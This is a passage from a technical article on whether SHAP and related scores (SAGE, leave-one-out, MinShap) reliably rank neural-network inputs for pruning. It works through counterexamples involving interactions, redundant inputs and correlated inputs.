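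Typical scores are much larger than the guarantee allows. An example's SHAP values add up to the difference between its output and the average output, so the inputs' mean absolute scores add up to at least the average size of that difference. If that average size is 0.2, the scores of 20 inputs average at least 0.01, which is 400 times too large for the guarantee. KernelSHAP's sampling error η has to be as small as the scores do, because the theorem multiplies it by the same factor of 400.

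A step in the proof gives a more useful bound, which is that the mean squared error is at most *d*² times the mean *squared* SHAP value. If all of an input's SHAP values are about 0.005 in size, their mean square is 0.000025, and with 20 inputs the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. To guarantee the same maximum error, the published bound needs scores 200 times smaller. Using the tighter bound only requires squaring the SHAP values before averaging them.

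Both bounds describe the average error on shuffled data, which can differ greatly from the error on real data. Suppose the 20 inputs are ten yes/no columns, each split evenly, and an exact copy of each. After shuffling, all ten pairs match, as they do in every real row, in only 1 row out of 1,024. A replacement function that was completely wrong on those rows would add less than 0.001 to the mean squared error. It could therefore meet a bound of 0.01 and still be wrong on every real example.

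The theorem also covers removing one input at a time. When the columns are independent, as they are after shuffling, the squared errors from removing several inputs can at worst add up, so removing ten inputs makes the bound up to ten times larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to give a widespread practice a sound basis. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing inputs, because better methods exist.

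### Do trained networks behave like the ring?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their examples with the linear program and did not look for the effect in trained networks. The developers mentioned in the previous section also designed their models to hide discrimination from SHAP. These results prove that the effect is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

The four-point example gives some idea of what training would have to do. The data fix the output at the four real points and leave the corners free. Suppose a network matches the data, gives 0 at (0,0), and gives some value *k* at (1,1) and (1,−1) and −*k* at the opposite corners. The scores on real data then depend on *k*:

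| Output *k* at the corners (1,1) and (1,−1) | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −3 | 0 | 1/2 |

A network that learned the simplest rule, output = *x*₁, has *k* = 1 and gets the right scores. One that outputs 0 at unfamiliar combinations still ranks *x*₁ first. The two inputs tie only if the network fully reverses the effect of *x*₁ at the corners, and the score of *x*₁ reaches zero only if the reversed effect is three times as strong as the real one. Training doesn't favor such a reversal, so an exact zero is unlikely to arise by accident. Moderate errors in the scores arise more easily, especially when the inputs depend on each other so strongly that most shuffled combinations never occur.

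A researcher can check a network by computing the scores on both real and shuffled rows. If a low-ranked input scores much higher on the shuffled rows, its low rank depends on which rows the researcher chose to explain. But the shuffled scores may lead the researcher to keep inputs that could be removed, because they also reflect the network's behaviour on impossible examples. In the four-point example, shuffling gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same score, even though *x*₂ isn't needed for any real prediction.

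### Interactions

A low score can also hide a large loss when all the inputs are independent and every combination occurs. Let ten inputs and an eleventh, *z*, each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$Y=x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}+0.2z.$$

If even one of the ten inputs is unknown, the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its expected value is 0. The expected value changes to ±1 only when the last of the ten becomes known. Each input is last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of ±0.1. The input *z* adds ±0.2 whenever it becomes known, regardless of the order. The ranking therefore puts *z* first, with a score of 0.2, and the ten others tie for last with 0.1.

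The losses from removing inputs are in the opposite order to the SHAP ranking. Without *z*, the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of 0.04. If any one of the ten is missing, the product is unpredictable and the error is 1, which is 96% of the variance of *Y*. Since *z* ranks first, any cut that follows the ranking removes at least one of the ten. Retraining doesn't help, because the remaining inputs carry no information about the missing one. Shuffling doesn't change the scores, because the columns are already independent.

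This example also shows that the factor *d*² in the sharper bound can't be reduced in general. Without *z*, the example has ten inputs, each with a mean squared SHAP value of 0.01. Multiplying that value by 10² gives 1, which is exactly the error that removing an input causes.

A network would struggle to learn a product of ten inputs, because any nine of them together give no information about the answer. But SHAP can rank inputs in the wrong order for pruning even when the product has only two. In *Y* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*z*, the input *z* scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5 each, yet removing *z* causes an error of 0.36, while removing either of the others causes an error of 1. SHAP divides the effect of an interaction equally among its inputs, but removing any one of them eliminates the whole effect.

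### Inputs that rarely matter

As with the metal-poor stars in the previous section, averaging can hide an input that matters mainly to a rare group. If an input has a SHAP value of 0.8 in 0.5% of cases and 0 in the rest, its score is 0.004. An input that shifts every prediction by 0.01 scores 2.5 times as high, although it never changes a prediction much.

A genetic marker that raises the predicted risk for one patient in 200 could behave like this. If the marker simply adds 0.8 to the output, its score is about 0.008 instead of 0.004, because its absence gives the other 199 patients a small negative SHAP value. A random sample of 100 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody with the marker, and a sample of 1,000 still has a 0.7% chance.

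Whether the low rank is a mistake depends on the purpose of the network. Removing this input adds only about 0.003 to the mean squared error, which matters little if the goal is average accuracy, but it makes the prediction wrong by 0.8 for patients with the marker. Squaring the SHAP values before averaging also helps, because it ranks the rare input above the steady one, with root-mean-square scores of 0.057 and 0.01. Scoring each patient group separately also reveals such inputs, if the researcher knows which groups to examine.

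### Relevant inputs with a SHAP value of zero

A broader objection is that SHAP misjudges importance even for a single prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation logically, as a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper shows that a relevant input can have a SHAP value of zero and an irrelevant input can have the largest SHAP value.

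One of their examples has three inputs that are 0 or 1, with *x*₃ acting as a switch. The output is *x*₁ if *x*₃ is 0 and *x*₂ if *x*₃ is 1. At (1,1,1) the output is 1, and two smallest sets of inputs guarantee it, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}. The switch is relevant because it belongs to one of these sets, but its SHAP value is 0, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ have values of 0.125 and 0.375. Learning the value of *x*₃ lowers the expected output by 1/4 if only *x*₁ is known and raises it by 1/4 if only *x*₂ is known. These two effects cancel, and in all other cases learning *x*₃ doesn't change the expected output.

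The switch's score isn't zero, however, when averaged over all eight combinations. The mean absolute scores are 1/4 each for *x*₁ and *x*₂ and 1/8 for the switch. The ranking is still misleading, in another case of an interaction, because the switch scores half as much as the others even though removing any one of the three leaves a best possible accuracy of 75%.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any odd number of inputs from three up. Their construction takes any function, copies it onto a second set of inputs, and adds a switch between the two. This gives at least 14 examples among the more than four billion yes/no functions of five inputs. They describe their lower bounds as loose, so this count doesn't show how common the problem is.

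A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), counted how often an irrelevant input outscores a relevant one in models that other people had published. In a decision tree that diagnoses patients from nine inputs, such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness, this happened for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or 19.7%. In a second published tree the figure was 16.8%. A relevant input scored exactly zero much less often, for two patients in the first tree. These calculations treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is not true of real patients.

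*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the argument to models with numerical outputs, including smooth functions. One of its example functions gives 1 whenever *x*₁ is 1. When *x*₁ is 0, it gives −1/2 if *x*₂ is 0 and 3/2 if *x*₂ is 1. At (1,1), *x*₁ alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and that of *x*₂ is 1/4. Averaged over the four combinations, the absolute SHAP values are 1/4 for *x*₁ and 1/2 for *x*₂. This ranking is correct, because the mean squared error is 0.5 without *x*₂ and 0.31 without *x*₁. The example is therefore a fair criticism of using SHAP to explain one prediction, but not of the averaged ranking in this case.

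The dispute is mainly about what a score should measure. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant input deserves no credit because changing the prediction never requires changing that input. SHAP measures how much an input moves the average output, and an input can do that without being needed to guarantee the prediction. NeurIPS, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, and the reviews are public. Other researchers have accepted the criticism. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which applies Shapley values to database queries, treats zero credit for irrelevant items as a very natural requirement and notes that SHAP doesn't meet it.

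### Redefining the score

Critics disagree about where SHAP goes wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the Shapley formula's use of every subset of inputs, including some that should not count. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024; AAAI 2025), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the formula and change the value function. They replace a subset's average output with a value of 1 if fixing its inputs guarantees the prediction, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. They prove that an input's new score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. For the function just described, with no tolerance, the new scores at (1,1) are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

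This definition would suit pruning well. Changing only an input that is irrelevant to a prediction can't change the prediction by more than the tolerance. An input that scored zero on every explained example could therefore take any fixed value, and the predictions for those examples would stay within the tolerance.

Létoffé and colleagues prove, however, that the new scores are NP-hard to compute, even for some simple logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to calculate. This means that no known method is fast in all cases. *Shapley Revisited* adds that any measure with this property has the same problem, because deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. A large network with continuous inputs would also need a threshold for how much change in the output counts, since almost every input can change it slightly.

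Létoffé and colleagues offer a substitute that needs less computation. They run the standard SHAP software on a function that gives 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees with 112 possible examples in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one 43 times, and the substitute never did. However, the researchers took these trees from their own earlier collection of problem cases, and the substitute carries no guarantee. Their *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still maintains that SHAP's usual value function is flawed, while acknowledging a controversy over how their kind of explanation relates to the older logic of abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation.

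### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on any attribution method that is complete and linear, properties that correspond to the efficiency and additivity axioms of the Shapley value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both such methods. For any share and almost any behaviour of the model near the explained example, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Even when an input's share is zero, the output may therefore rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat as the input increases. Using the share alone to tell whether the output rises or falls is no better than guessing.

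SHAP compares an example with background data, so an input can have a SHAP value of 0 even where a small change to it would change the output. Suppose a model's output equals its only input, *x*, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the background data. At *x* = 0 the output equals its average, so the SHAP value is 0, although the output changes with *x* as fast there as anywhere else.

The theorem is a smaller problem for pruning than for explaining a single prediction. The average of the absolute SHAP values in this example is 1/2, so the ranking would not miss the input. To mislead a ranking, a function's SHAP values have to be small across most of the data, as the ring function's are, not just at one chosen data point. The misleading model can also be any model in the class, so the theorem doesn't show how often training produces one.

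*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this result relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces, and proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs. In the ten-way product, treating the ten inputs as one player gives them a score of 1, five times that of *z*, so a ranking of groups would keep all ten. But the researcher has to identify the group before computing its score, and the individual scores don't help with that, because ten unrelated inputs that each add ±0.1 would have the same scores.

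## Does a high score show that an input is needed?

A SHAP ranking can also put an input near the top that a retrained network could do without. Keeping that input wastes a measurement, and if the researcher keeps a fixed number of inputs, it may also take the place of one that the network needs.

A high score may not show that an input is needed, mainly because the Shapley value averages what the input adds to every possible subset of the others, including subsets that nobody would use. Someone pruning a network needs to know what the input adds to one subset, the inputs that will remain. Sarpong and Commey therefore say that using a global Shapley score to select inputs is a separate modelling decision, which the axioms behind the score don't settle.

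### Two small games

Fryer and colleagues use two three-player games to illustrate the problem. In the first, the players share a taxi along one road, and player 3 lives farthest away. The driver earns 10 if player 3 is aboard, 7 if player 2 is the farthest passenger, and 3 if player 1 rides alone. Player 3 alone brings in the full 10, so the best group doesn't need the other two.

The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. Player 1, for example, adds 3 when it enters first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise. The ranking correctly puts player 3 at the top, but the sizes of the scores are misleading. A rule that kept every player whose score is at least a tenth of the total would keep all three.

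In the second game, player 1 is a "secret holder" who earns nothing alone. Players 2 and 3 each earn 7 alone and still earn only 7 together. Any group that combines player 1 with at least one of the others earns 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so the ranking puts player 1 last. Yet removing player 1 cuts the payoff from 10 to 7, while removing either player 2 or player 3 leaves it at 10. Players 2 and 3 are redundant with each other, but each gets credit for the orders in which it joins before the other.

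An exact Shapley calculation computes the payoff of every group of inputs, so its intermediate results already include the best group of any size, but averaging discards that information. Fryer and colleagues add that the values divide up the payoff of the full group, which may not be the best one. If the payoff includes a penalty for each extra input, a smaller group can have a higher payoff than the full group, but the Shapley values still add up to the full group's payoff.

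### A redundant input in first place

Fryer and colleagues also use an example from Ma and Tourani in which the redundant input gets the highest score. Three independent inputs, *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃, each have a variance of 4. The outcome *Y* is their sum plus noise. A fourth input, *Z*, is the same sum plus separate noise, and both noise terms have a variance of 4. Someone who knows all three *X* inputs learns nothing more about *Y* from *Z*, because *Z* adds only its own noise.

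Let the payoff of a group of inputs be the variance of *Y* that the best possible prediction from that group explains. *Y* has a variance of 16, of which 4 is unpredictable noise, so all four inputs explain 12. Each known *X* explains 4. If *r* of the *X* inputs are unknown, subtracting the known ones from *Z* leaves the sum of the unknown ones plus noise. The unknown inputs have a total variance of 4*r* and the noise in *Z* has a variance of 4, so *Z* explains a fraction *r*/(*r* + 1) of the 4*r* that the unknown inputs contribute to the variance of *Y*.

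| Number of *X* inputs known | Explained without *Z* | Explained with *Z* | *Z* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 9.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

In a random order of the four inputs, *Z* is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, about 4.08. The other three split the remaining 7.92 equally, at about 2.64 each. *Z* ranks first, although it adds nothing once the others are known.

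The three highest-ranked inputs are *Z* and two of the *X* inputs, which together explain 10 of the available 12, while the three *X* inputs explain all 12. *Z*'s rank is justified if only one or two inputs are kept. It explains 9 alone, compared with 4 for each *X* input, and *Z* with one *X* input explains more than two *X* inputs do. Because *Z* belongs in the best set of two but not in the best set of three, no fixed ranking can select the best set at both sizes.

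SHAP uses a different payoff, and its result depends on the version. Suppose a network has learned the best possible rule, which adds up the three *X* inputs and ignores *Z*. Interventional SHAP gives *Z* a mean absolute score of 0 and each *X* a score of 1.60, which is the correct ranking. Observational SHAP gives *Z* 1.21 and each *X* 1.15, because knowing *Z* changes the expected values of the *X* inputs, so it would rank the unused input first.

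### Output and error

Even without redundancy, a high SHAP score doesn't show that an input improves the predictions, because an input also gets a score if the network has merely fitted a coincidence in it, as the first section mentioned. Suppose the outcome is *X* + 0.3*V* plus noise, and a network has learned *X* + 0.3*V* + 0.5*W*, where *W* is unrelated to the outcome. All three inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The mean absolute SHAP scores are 0.80 for *X*, 0.40 for *W* and 0.24 for *V*, so a researcher who drops the input with the lowest score drops *V*. That raises the mean squared error on new examples by 0.09, whereas dropping *W* would have lowered it by 0.25.

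SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), introduced by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, divides up the reduction in error instead of the output. The payoff of a subset *S* is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr].$$

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, *f*_∅ is the network's average prediction, and *f*_S is its expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The payoff is how much knowing the inputs in *S* reduces the loss compared with always predicting the average, and the SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game. In the example, they are 1 for *X*, 0.09 for *V* and −0.25 for *W*. The negative value shows that *W* is harmful, which a mean absolute score can't show because it is never negative.

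The researcher has to calculate SAGE on examples that the network did not train on. On the training examples, the coincidence in *W* that the network fitted does reduce the error, so *W* would look useful.

Covert and colleagues show that an input's SAGE value is also the average of its SHAP values for the loss on each example, with the signs kept. Computing it that way is slow, so they instead add the inputs in many random orders and record how much the loss falls as each one becomes available. They also measure the uncertainty of the estimates, and the calculation can stop when it is small enough.

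### What the simulations found

Fryer and colleagues compared mean absolute SHAP with SAGE in three simulations. For the first two, they generated a million examples and trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The first simulation used the *Z* example. In the second, *X*₁ takes one of four values and almost determines two yes/no inputs, *X*₂ and *X*₃. The outcome is likely when *X*₂ and *X*₃ match and unlikely when they differ, so *X*₁ is redundant once both are known. In the third, the inputs are independent and the outcome is 2*X*₂ + 2*X*₃ + 2.2*X*₁*X*₂ + 2.2*X*₁*X*₃ plus noise. Like the secret holder, *X*₁ has no effect of its own but changes the effects of the others.

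| Simulation | Best inputs to keep | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sum *Z* | *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ | *Z* 1.4, each *X* 1.1 | *Z* 1, each *X* 4 |
| Four-valued *X*₁ | *X*₂, *X*₃ | *X*₁ 1.43, *X*₂ 0.50, *X*₃ 0.40 | *X*₁ 0.0003, *X*₂ 0.0797, *X*₃ 0.0787 |
| Secret holder | *X*₁ with *X*₂ or *X*₃ | *X*₁ 0.97, *X*₂ 1.52, *X*₃ 1.48 | *X*₁ 4.6, *X*₂ 5.8, *X*₃ 5.9 |

Mean absolute SHAP ranked the inputs badly in all three cases, and SAGE did so in one. Fryer and colleagues designed these cases to expose failures, so the count doesn't show how often a SHAP ranking goes wrong on ordinary data. None of the models was a neural network, and the failures vary in size. In the third simulation, keeping *X*₂ and *X*₃ explains a variance of 8, compared with 8.84 for the best pair and 17.68 for all three inputs. Fryer and colleagues tried 6,561 combinations of the coefficients and found the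 secret-holder pattern only where the interaction coefficient exceeded the direct one by less than about 0.4.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) trained XGBoost on 100 random resamples of each of two synthetic classification data sets with six relevant inputs, then kept the top six inputs by each score. When the rarer class had 100 cases per input, hardly any selection matched the six relevant inputs. With 200 cases per input, SAGE usually found the correct six, but mean absolute SHAP rarely did. Yet the models predicted almost perfectly with all the selections. Choosing the wrong inputs can matter a great deal when the aim is to find the causes of a failure, even if it has very little effect on predicting one.

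### Why SAGE still averages over subsets

SAGE replaces the payoff but keeps the Shapley formula, so its success in the *Z* example needs another explanation. In the original definition, *f*_S fills in unknown inputs given the known ones, as observational SHAP does. For a network that has learned the best rule, the SAGE values then equal the 4.08 and 2.64 calculated above, and *Z* still ranks first. The practical algorithm uses the same interventional shortcut as most SHAP software, drawing unknown inputs from their overall distribution. The same network's SAGE values are then 0 for *Z* and 4 for each *X*. The published scores of 1 and 4 are much closer to these interventional values.

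In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) use what they call the minimal axiom, which requires a score to be zero exactly when the input adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. They prove that observational SAGE violates this axiom and that interventional SAGE satisfies it. In their simplest example, two inputs have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends only on the first. The second input alone explains 36% of the outcome's variance, so observational SAGE gives it 18% of the total credit, although it is redundant given the first.

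Interventional SAGE passes because the best possible predictor ignores redundant inputs, so changing them doesn't affect its loss. The proof assumes this ideal predictor, which a trained network only approximates. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested trained models by shuffling one input at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy. Redundant inputs scored close to zero for most kinds of model. When correlations between inputs reached 0.9, redundant inputs sometimes got small positive scores in an MLP, though much lower than those of the relevant inputs.

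The proof also assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't cover the two temperature columns from the first section, where each is redundant but a network may use both. Even when redundant inputs correctly score zero, the remaining inputs can still be ranked in the wrong order. In the secret-holder simulation, every input is relevant, and SAGE ranks *X*₁ last because it splits the value of each interaction equally.

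### Leave-one-out importance

The most direct way to measure whether a network needs an input is to train another network without it and compare the errors. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". It tests the third claim from the first section, that a retrained network can do without the input. In the *Z* example, leaving out any *X* increases the error by 2, while leaving out *Z* doesn't increase it, so LOCO identifies *Z* as the redundant input.

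Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values are far more complicated than leave-one-out scores, take far more computation, and offer little extra. They show that if the payoff is the reduction in squared error, a Shapley value is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over models trained on subsets of the inputs. Most of those models predict badly, and they question whether an input's performance in a bad model should count. They also see no reason why the importance of interacting inputs should add up to a total. A leave-one-out score is easy to interpret as the rise in error from dropping the input, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning. Computing accurate Shapley values this way can require retraining thousands of models, because the number of sampled subsets has to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

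An example with two inputs shows how far the measures can differ. Let *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Together they explain a variance of 3.8, and each has a Shapley value of 1.9. Dropping either one and retraining raises the error by only 0.19, or 5% of that variance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman don't regard 0.19 as a good measure of importance either. They want to measure how strongly the outcome depends on an input, regardless of how well the other inputs predict it. They recommend a normalised version that divides the leave-one-out score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. Here that part is also 0.19, so the normalised score is 1, the square of the input's coefficient. For pruning, the unnormalised score is better because it equals the loss from removing the input.

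The main argument for averaging is that it gives credit to inputs that can replace each other. In the secret-holder game, players 2 and 3 both have a leave-one-out score of 0, since either one makes the other unnecessary. Removing both would leave only player 1, who earns nothing alone. Covert and colleagues point out that leave-one-out scores also make two perfectly correlated inputs look unimportant, even if the outcome depends heavily on the information they share. The Shapley value gives each input half of the credit, so at least one is likely to be kept. Removing one input at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal also avoids the problem.

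Averaging over smaller models also makes the scores steadier. A leave-one-out score is the difference between the errors of two separately trained models, and for a minor input it can be smaller than the variation between training runs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial redundant input to bicycle-hire data, with a correlation of 0.9 to a combination of the real inputs. Its leave-one-out scores varied widely and were often not zero, even though its true score is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that averaging can partly reduce the distortion from correlation. They suggest still averaging, but giving more weight to smaller models that predict well and whose inputs are nearly independent of the one being scored.

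### Taking the minimum

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) look for a measure that is stable because it uses many subsets, but that can be interpreted like leave-one-out. They compute an input's contribution in many orders, as for a Shapley value, and then take the smallest contribution instead of the average. They reason that a redundant input contributes nothing in any order that places it after the inputs that make it redundant, so one such order is enough to show that it is redundant.

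Their example is a chain in which *X*₁ influences *X*₂, *X*₂ influences *X*₃, and *X*₃ influences *Y*. *X*₁ has a variance of 1, and each step adds new noise of variance 1. Alone, *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the variance in *Y*, but *X*₁ and *X*₂ add nothing once *X*₃ is known.

| Order of arrival | *X*₁ adds | *X*₂ adds | *X*₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
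| *X*₁, *X*₃, *X*₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *X*₂, *X*₁, *X*₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *X*₂, *X*₃, *X*₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *X*₃, *X*₁, *X*₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *X*₃, *X*₂, *X*₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values give more than a third of the credit to two redundant inputs. The minimum gives credit only to *X*₃. It also works in the *Z* example, where it is 0 for *Z* and 1/3 for each *X*, the amount an *X* adds when only *Z* is known.

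The method depends on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. If an input adds nothing to some subset, it must also add nothing to any larger subset. The condition holds if two assumptions about the data are true:

- **Faithfulness:** inputs are independent of the outcome only because of the causal structure, and never because effects happen to cancel.
- **No reverse causation:** the outcome doesn't influence any of the inputs.

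Medical data often break the second assumption. Suppose a network diagnoses an infection from skin temperature and room temperature. Infection raises skin temperature, and so does a warm room. Room temperature alone doesn't help predict infection, so its minimum is 0 and MinShap would discard it, even though it helps the network interpret the skin reading.

Interactions can cause the same error. In the previous section's example *Y* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*z*, with inputs of ±1, neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ adds anything alone, so the minimum contribution of each is 0. MinShap would keep only *z*, the input whose removal hurts predictions least. In the secret-holder simulation it would discard *X*₁, which SHAP and SAGE also rank last. The ordinary Shapley value at least gives such inputs part of the credit.

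| Example | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (players 1, 2, 3) | 1, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Secret-holder game (players 1, 2, 3) | 2, 4, 4 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Noisy sum (*Z*, each *X*) | 4.08, 2.64 | 0, 2 | 0, 1/3 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*z* (*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.36 | 1, 1, 0.36 | 0, 0, 0.36 |

The Shapley values in the last row divide up explained variance. They correctly rank *z* last, whereas mean absolute SHAP ranks it first.

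Zheng and Raskutti mostly tested MinShap with XGBoost, but they also ran a smaller simulation with a two-layer ReLU network. It used 10 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, with 50 runs for each of four kinds of data. They calculated the minimum over 10 random orders and used a significance test to decide which inputs to keep. Leave-one-out importance with a similar test was about as accurate on two of the four kinds of data, but it kept irrelevant inputs more than half the time. MinShap also chose more consistent sets on three of the four kinds, where the average overlap between the sets from two runs was 0.89 to 0.99, against 0.72 or 0.73 for leave-one-out. On the fourth, where some inputs switch the effects of others on and off, the overlap was 0.57 for MinShap and 0.94 for leave-one-out. The simulation didn't include a SHAP ranking, so it doesn't show how much a researcher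 would gain by switching from mean absolute SHAP.

MinShap also takes more computation than SHAP, because it trains a model for each step of each input order. With ten orders of ten inputs, that means training about 100 networks. Replacing missing inputs with their averages in the original network avoids this training, but then the scores no longer measure what a retrained network could do.

The minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, and it falls further as the number of orders grows. MinShap therefore misses inputs that matter when there are few examples or many relevant inputs. On California house price data with eight inputs, MinShap with a random forest kept only income, latitude and longitude. The mean squared error was 0.346, compared with 0.320 for the seven inputs that leave-one-out kept. With XGBoost, MinShap kept four inputs and leave-one-out again kept seven, and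 the errors were almost equal, at 0.328 and 0.326.

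## What happens to the ranking when inputs are correlated?

The noisy sum *Z* in the previous section ranked too high because a Shapley value averages over subsets that lack the inputs that *Z* duplicates. Separately, when two columns carry the same signal, many different sets of weights give the same predictions, and interventional SHAP values depend on which set training found.

### Split credit

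Let a network compute

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.6x_3.$$

All three inputs are standard normal. The first two are always identical, and *x*₃ is independent of them. On real data the output equals *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₃, which has a variance of 1.36. The signal in *x*₁ accounts for 74% of that variance and *x*₃ for 26%.

Because the network is linear, each interventional SHAP value is the input's weight times its deviation from the mean. The absolute deviation averages 0.80 here, so the scores are 0.40 for *x*₁, 0.40 for *x*₂ and 0.48 for *x*₃, and *x*₃ ranks first. Keeping only *x*₃ preserves 26% of the output's variance, whereas a network retrained on either *x*₁ or *x*₂, which carry the same signal, would explain 74%. Keeping *x*₁ is also better without retraining. With *x*₂ and *x*₃ fixed at their means, the network outputs 0.5*x*₁, which explains 55% of the original output's variance.

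Keeping two inputs does no harm here, because the top two are *x*₃ and one of the copies. The damage grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten identical columns each have a weight of 0.1, and five independent inputs each have a weight of 0.15. Each copy scores 0.08 and each independent input scores 0.12. Keeping the top five of these 15 inputs removes all ten copies and 90% of the variance. Ten blood tests that all track the same condition could produce this pattern.

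### Large weights that cancel

Correlation can also raise scores. Suppose the network computes *f* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ and the two inputs are again identical. On real data the output equals *x*₁, and its average absolute value is 0.80. But *x*₁ scores 2.39 and *x*₂ scores 1.60, three times and twice the average absolute value of the output. The signed SHAP values, 3*x*₁ and −2*x*₂, partly cancel when added to give the output, but the scores miss this cancellation because they average absolute values.

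If we add an independent input *x*₃ with a weight of 1.5, it scores 1.20 and ranks last, although it accounts for 69% of the output's variance. Keeping the top two inputs leaves two copies of the weaker signal, which explain 31%. Keeping *x*₁ and *x*₃ instead would explain all of the variance.

Weights like these can come from fitting noise. In a linear regression with *n* examples and a noise variance of σ², if the two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the gap between their fitted weights has a variance of

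$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.999, the gap between the two fitted weights has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the true weights are 0.5 each, fitted weights of 3 and −2 would not be unusual. Gradient descent reaches such weights slowly, because in a linear model with this correlation it adjusts the gap about 2,000 times more slowly than the sum of the weights. Early stopping and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, therefore make large, mostly cancelling weights less likely in a neural network.

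### Correlated inputs in two neural networks

Particle physicists ran into both effects when they tried to explain a classifier of jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Jets that start from a gluon usually contain more particles and are wider than jets that start from a quark. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) trained a simple neural network on four measurements of simulated jets: the number of particles, the width, the concentration of momentum in a few particles, and the energy correlation, which measures how energy is spread between pairs of particles. They then computed SHAP values for the network's output.

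The energy correlation ranked first, ahead of the number of particles. Vent and colleagues regard this as an artefact, because both their analysis of a larger network and earlier studies point to the number of particles as the main signal. Used alone, the number of particles also separates the two kinds of jet better. Formulas that they fitted to single-input networks reached an AUC of 0.839 with the number of particles and 0.793 with the energy correlation. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random quark jet above a random gluon jet.)

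Narrow jets are typically quark jets, but a small width got negative SHAP values, which push the prediction towards gluon. Vent and colleagues attribute this mismatch to SHAP filling in the number of particles without regard to the width. Alternatively, the network may use the width to correct its response to the number of particles, much as −2*x*₂ corrects 3*x*₁. In that case interventional SHAP describes the network accurately, but its values don't show whether narrow jets are typically quark or gluon jets.

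The ranking also depended on which other measurements the network received. When Vent and colleagues changed the set to include more correlated measurements, the number of particles moved back to first place and the energy correlation's effect reversed direction. They addressed this by building inputs with little correlation. For example, they replaced the width with a ratio that hardly depends on the number of particles. The SHAP values for that input then made physical sense, and the AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.872.

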